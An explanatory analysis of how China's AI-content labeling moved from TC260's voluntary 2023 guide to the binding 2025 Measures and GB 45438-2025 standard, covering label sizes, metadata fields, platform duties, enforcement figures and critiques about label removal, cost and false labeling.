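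The guide was not addressed to social media and video platforms unless they also offered generative AI, even though they had the best chance of showing labels to the public. A platform did not have to look for the AIGC field in an upload, preserve it or warn viewers. Hidden watermarks would have been little help to a platform that chose to check, because, as Srinivasan points out, a developer can build a detector only for its own watermark. The platform would have needed a tool from every provider whose content its users might upload. The guide required each provider to have such a tool, but apparently not to share it. Platforms got their own labeling duties only in 2025, when they had to start adding metadata to content that they confirmed or suspected was AI-generated, as Inside Privacy's *China Releases New Labeling Requirements for AI-Generated Content* describes.

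## From the 2023 guide to the binding labeling rules of 2025

In September 2024, about a year after the labeling guide, the CAC released drafts of two binding texts for comment. The draft Labeling Measures set out who has to label AI content, and a draft mandatory standard set out how. Norton Rose Fulbright's *China's proposed AI labelling regulations* describes the standard as the implementing rule for the Measures. TC260 took comments on the standard from 14 September to 13 November, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Information Security Standardisation Technical Committee adopted standard on labeling method* (2025). That was 60 days, compared with three for the guide.

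The final standard is the Standardization Administration of China's *Labeling method for content generated by artificial intelligence* (2025), numbered GB 45438-2025 and dated 28 February 2025. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) issued the Measures on 7 March with the ministries for industry and public security and the broadcasting regulator. They are available in English as the CAC's *Measures for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The CAC announced both texts on 14 March, and both took effect on 1 September.

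Loeb & Loeb's *China's AI-Labeling Measures and Mandatory National Standards Take Effect September 1* (2025) credits TC260 and the market regulator with finalizing the standard, but the standard's drafters are as hard to identify as the guide's. Yu Yonghe, head of the CAC's Network Management Technology Bureau, wrote in February 2026 that experts in law, technology and standards had contributed and that leading platforms had tested the system. Yu's article, translated in Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China's AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules* (2026), names none of them. It is unclear from the public record whether the same institutions worked on both documents, since no list of drafters is available for either.

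### What changed, item by item

The guide's column in this table follows Inside Privacy's summary, so "none" means that the law firm lists no such provision.

| Item | 2023 guide | 2025 rules | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label in a chat window | Constant line of text, or faint text across the background | Constant text near the output or elsewhere on the screen, including the background | Kept |
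| Label inside text | None | Words or a small "AI" mark at the start, middle or end; a notice on the screen can replace it | Added |
| Size on images and video | 0.3% of the picture or 20 pixels tall | Text at least 5% as tall as the picture's shortest side | Changed |
| Position on images and video | Preferably in a corner | At an edge or in a corner | Changed |
| Timing in video | None | In the opening frames, for at least 2 seconds | Added |
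| Label in audio | None | Spoken notice or a rhythm; a notice on the screen can replace it | Added |
| Notice when AI takes over from a person | Text or voice | None | Dropped |
| Metadata | Provider, time, content ID | Seven fields, without the time | Changed |
| Watermark inside the content | Expected for images, video and audio | Encouraged | Made optional |
| Tool for extracting the watermark | Expected | None | Dropped |
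| Social media and video platforms | None | Check metadata, warn viewers, add their own details | Added |
| App stores | None | Ask whether an app generates content and check its labeling documents | Added |
| Users | None | Declare AI content when they post it | Added |

The new size rule closes the loophole for large pictures. The label must now be 54 pixels tall on a 1920×1080 video frame and 108 pixels tall on a 3840×2160 frame, whereas the guide accepted 20 pixels on both. The guide and the new rule require the same height only when the shortest side is 400 pixels.

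The rule on timing is more lenient. A ten-minute video meets the standard with a label that disappears after two seconds, and trimming the opening removes it. The Measures also require a notice around the video player, but a downloaded copy of the file does not include that notice.

A provider can label audio with a spoken notice or the rhythm "short-long, short-short", which is Morse code for "AI". Yu explains that a spoken notice can be too long for a short clip. The rhythm is shorter, but only listeners who know what it means will understand it.

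The rules partly close the guide's gap on copied text. When a service offers a function for downloading, copying or exporting output, the provider must ensure that the file contains an explicit label. This clearly covers a document exported from a chatbot, but it may not cover a paragraph that a user selects by hand and pastes into an email, since no file is involved.

Under Article 9, providers can also leave the explicit label off if a user asks. They must first make the user's duties clear in a user agreement, and must keep logs for at least six months. The user has to declare and label the content before publishing it. The metadata label stays in the file either way.

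The largest addition is a set of duties for platforms, which now sort uploads into three groups. If the metadata identifies a file as AI-generated, the platform tells viewers so. If there is no such metadata but the user declares the content as AI-generated, the platform tells viewers that it may be. If there is neither metadata nor a declaration, but the platform detects a visible label or other traces of AI, it marks the content as suspected of being AI-generated.

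The 2025 Measures also extend the 2022 ban on tampering with labels to cover forging them and supplying tools to remove, alter, hide or forge them, but they forbid only "malicious" conduct. An app that drops metadata to save space would probably not break this particular ban.

### One label in two formats

Suppose a fictional company, ExampleAI, generates a picture and gives it the number IMG00417. In the 2023 format, the metadata label would look roughly like this:

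```
AIGC: {"ServiceProvider": "ExampleAI", "Time": "2025-09-01",
       "ContentID": "IMG00417"}
```

In the 2025 format, the same picture has this label:

```
{"AIGC": {"Label": "1",
          "ContentProducer": "ExampleAI",
          "ProduceID": "IMG00417",
          "ReservedCode1": "",
          "ContentPropagator": "ExampleAI",
          "PropagateID": "IMG00417",
          "ReservedCode2": ""}}
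```

The first field holds 1 for content that is AI-generated, 2 for content that may be and 3 for suspected content, matching the three groups that platforms use. The company appears twice because the provider that first writes the label also fills in the platform fields with its own details. When a user posts the picture on a social network, the network replaces those two values with its own name and post number. If the picture is later posted on a second network, that network overwrites those values with its own. An investigator can see where the picture began and where it was last posted, but not where it was posted in between.

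The two reserved fields are for security, and providers may leave both empty. A provider can use one to store a code computed from the metadata, so that if someone later changes the metadata, it no longer matches the code. The standard's example is a 40-character string made with a hash function, which computes a short code from any data. A hash alone offers little protection against forgery, because a forger can edit the label and compute a new hash. A signature made with a secret key would prevent this, as long as platforms can check it.

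### Why the watermark became optional

Watermarks inside the content were expected under the 2023 guide, but Article 5 of the Measures only "encourages" them, while requiring a metadata label. The standard permits watermarks but does not require them, as an annex confirms. The 2025 rules have no equivalent of the guide's thresholds for cropped images and short clips.

The 2023 guide was voluntary, so it did not legally require providers to use this kind of watermark. But a provider that wanted to follow the guide had to build one, whereas since September 2025 a provider can comply fully with the binding rules without one.

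In answers to reporters about the Measures, the CAC said it had not made watermarks in multimedia files or hidden labels in text compulsory because they were still technically difficult or could raise companies' costs. Yu later acknowledged that the industry regards watermarks as a robust method, but argued that they require more skill than many small and medium-sized platforms have.

This is a reasonable argument for exempting small companies, but not for exempting the largest ones too. The providers of Doubao and DeepSeek could presumably afford to add a watermark. A rule that applied only above a certain number of users would have spared small providers and still covered much of the output. The only hidden label that the rules require is lost when someone takes a screenshot.

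### Does the standard descend from the guide?

None of the main 2025 documents cites the guide. The Measures cite as their basis the Cybersecurity Law and the regulations on recommendation algorithms, deep synthesis and generative AI. The standard cites the Measures and two other standards, one on drafting standards and one on encoding Chinese characters. Yu's history of the system goes straight from the 2023 regulations to 2025.

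In its answers to reporters, the CAC described metadata labels, text symbols and audio rhythms as innovative, low-cost methods. The symbols and rhythms were new, at least compared with the guide, but TC260 had published a format for metadata labels 18 months earlier.

The evidence that the 2025 rules descend from the 2023 guide is therefore the similarity of their texts. Both divide labels into those that people notice and those that software reads, but this is weak evidence because the deep synthesis rules had already made roughly the same distinction. The metadata format is stronger evidence, since both versions use the keyword "AIGC" followed by a bracketed list with the provider's name and a content number, and TC260 worked on both. The committee probably started from its own format and extended it for platforms, though no drafting note confirms this.

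The Measures and the standard do not repeal the guide, but following it is no longer enough. A provider that still used the guide's 20-pixel label on a full-size video, or its three-field metadata, would break the mandatory standard.

### TC260's later guides on labeling

The first of TC260's practice guides to the new standard came out alongside the Measures on 14 March 2025 and set the rules for the codes that identify providers and platforms, according to the CAC's announcement on zgm.cn (2025). The codes are useful because most Chinese companies have Chinese names, and under the standard, metadata values should consist mainly of basic Latin letters, digits and symbols.

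More drafts followed in June. Digital Policy Alert's *TC260 opened consultation on Guidelines on Identification Methods for AI-Generated Synthetic Text* (2025) describes one for documents, including PDF and Microsoft Word's format. Another covered how to protect the metadata itself, according to Digital Policy Alert's *TC260 opened consultation on Guidelines on Cybersecurity Protection for AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025). Comments on both ran from 24 June to 6 July. The guide for images covers formats such as JPEG, PNG and GIF. TC260 adopted it on 28 August, according to Digital Policy Alert's *TC260 adopted Guidelines on Identification Methods for AI-Generated Synthetic Image Content* (2025).

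These guides have a more secure position than the 2023 guide, which had to turn a general legal duty into pixel counts by itself. The new guides explain a mandatory standard that already contains the main numbers. Yu calls this arrangement "1+1+N" (one set of measures, one standard and any number of guides) and expects more guides, including some for AI agents and digital humans.

### What has happened since September 2025

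According to CAC figures reported by Yu, major AI services, including Doubao, DeepSeek, Qianwen and Wenxin, added labels to more than 150 billion pieces of content in the first four months and gave users over a billion files containing labels. Douyin, Bilibili, Xiaohongshu, Weibo and other platforms added notices to more than 220 million items.

These counts, which Yu calls preliminary, show that companies built labeling systems and used them on a huge scale. Yu gives no total for AI content, so the counts can't be used to work out how much went without a label. The two figures also measure different things. Most chatbot answers never reach a social network, so the gap between 150 billion and 220 million is not a failure rate.

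TC260's secretariat surveyed internet users one month after the rules took effect. Of the respondents, 76.4% had clearly noticed more labels, and 60% thought the labels alerted them effectively and helped them identify AI content. Yu's article does not report how many people responded or how the secretariat chose them. The survey also measures what people noticed, not whether the labels were correct or complete, and the secretariat helped produce the rules.

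The Oxford China Policy Lab's *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* (2026), the most detailed outside account, describes two kinds of enforcement. The CAC's *qinglang* ("clean and bright") campaigns deal mainly with companies. Officials look for unlabeled services, order app stores and platforms to remove them, and pursue businesses that help people strip labels. The police concentrate on users who spread AI-made false news.

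One CAC campaign removed 960,000 pieces of problematic content in two months, or about 16,000 a day. Missing labels were only one of the problems it covered. OCPL compares the removals with the more than 130 million videos uploaded to the Chinese internet every day, though most of those videos may not have needed a label.

Informal checks suggest that plenty of AI-generated content is still unlabeled. In February 2026, a researcher from the newsletter ChinaTalk found many unlabeled AI videos on Xiaohongshu (Rednote). OCPL reports more in early June, on Rednote and on WeChat's video channels, after another campaign had begun. Neither check has a sample size, and both relied on a person recognizing AI videos by eye. They show that unlabeled videos were easy to find, but not what share of AI videos lacked labels.

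Rednote also limits the reach of unlabeled AI posts on its own initiative and can suspend repeat offenders. From January to April 2026, it handled over a million cases of AI-related misconduct. More than 800,000 of these were accounts run by AI and nearly 150,000 were fake posts, so the total is of little use for judging labeling. OCPL attributes the platform's strictness partly to its business, which depends on users believing they are talking to people.

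AI services differ in how they treat requests for unlabeled output, even within one company. ByteDance's Dramart, a service for making short videos, explains the legal requirements to users who want an unmarked version. Its image and video generator Dreamina marks the output of free users and sells unmarked output to subscribers. Article 9 does not mention payment, so this appears to be legal if Dreamina has the required user agreement and logs. ByteDance's overseas service Seedance 2.0 adds no visible mark by default, and people in China can reach it through a VPN.

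### Removal, cost and false labels

Critics can object first that the labels are too easily lost or removed. The metadata is as easy to lose as it was under the guide, and OCPL found tools on GitHub, and others for sale on Taobao, that erase visible marks. Some AI companies' watermark removers work on the companies' own labels. OCPL reports no test of how many labels survive when files are sent through several platforms, so the size of the problem is unclear.

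The Measures ban malicious removal of labels and the tools for it, and Yu promises firm action against suppliers. If the metadata is gone, the platform can still rely on the user's declaration or look for traces of AI. But someone who strips a label is unlikely to declare the content, and detection is unreliable. OCPL cites research in which commercial detectors scored 91% on fully AI-generated images but only 55% on real images that AI had partly edited.

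Sources also disagree about how hard a platform must look for AI content. OCPL says platforms "must actively detect" it, while Yu says the system imposes no such requirement because many platforms lack the ability. Article 6 fits Yu's reading better, since it sets out what a platform must do once it has detected traces of AI generation but sets no minimum for the search. A platform with a poor detector may therefore comply while much of its AI content goes unmarked. TC260's practice guide on detection does not settle this, and OCPL considers it notably vague.

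CFEII's *Labeling management capability requirements for content generated by artificial intelligence* (2025), an industry standard from a federation of electronics and information companies, recommends that companies preserve labels when content changes format or moves between platforms. If a label cannot be carried over intact, the company has to respond, for instance by repairing it or recording the failure. The standard's scoring method assesses a company's procedures but doesn't measure the share of its files that keep their labels.

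The regulators made real concessions on cost. They dropped the watermark, allowed short text and audio marks, gave companies nearly six months to prepare and required metadata to record only the latest platform. Each concession makes content harder to trace, most clearly the last, since intermediate platforms need not be recorded. Small providers still have to label everything and submit labeling documents when they register an algorithm or undergo a security assessment. Neither the CAC nor Yu has published an estimate of what this costs them.

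Regulators have paid the least attention to false labels, which mark human work as AI-generated. According to OCPL, Rednote and Weibo users complain that platforms flag posts they wrote themselves, and some digital artists now livestream their work to prove they made it by hand. The wording "suspected" softens the accusation, and Yu encourages the public to report problems with labels. But the Measures give a wrongly flagged artist no right of appeal and set no limit on a platform's error rate.
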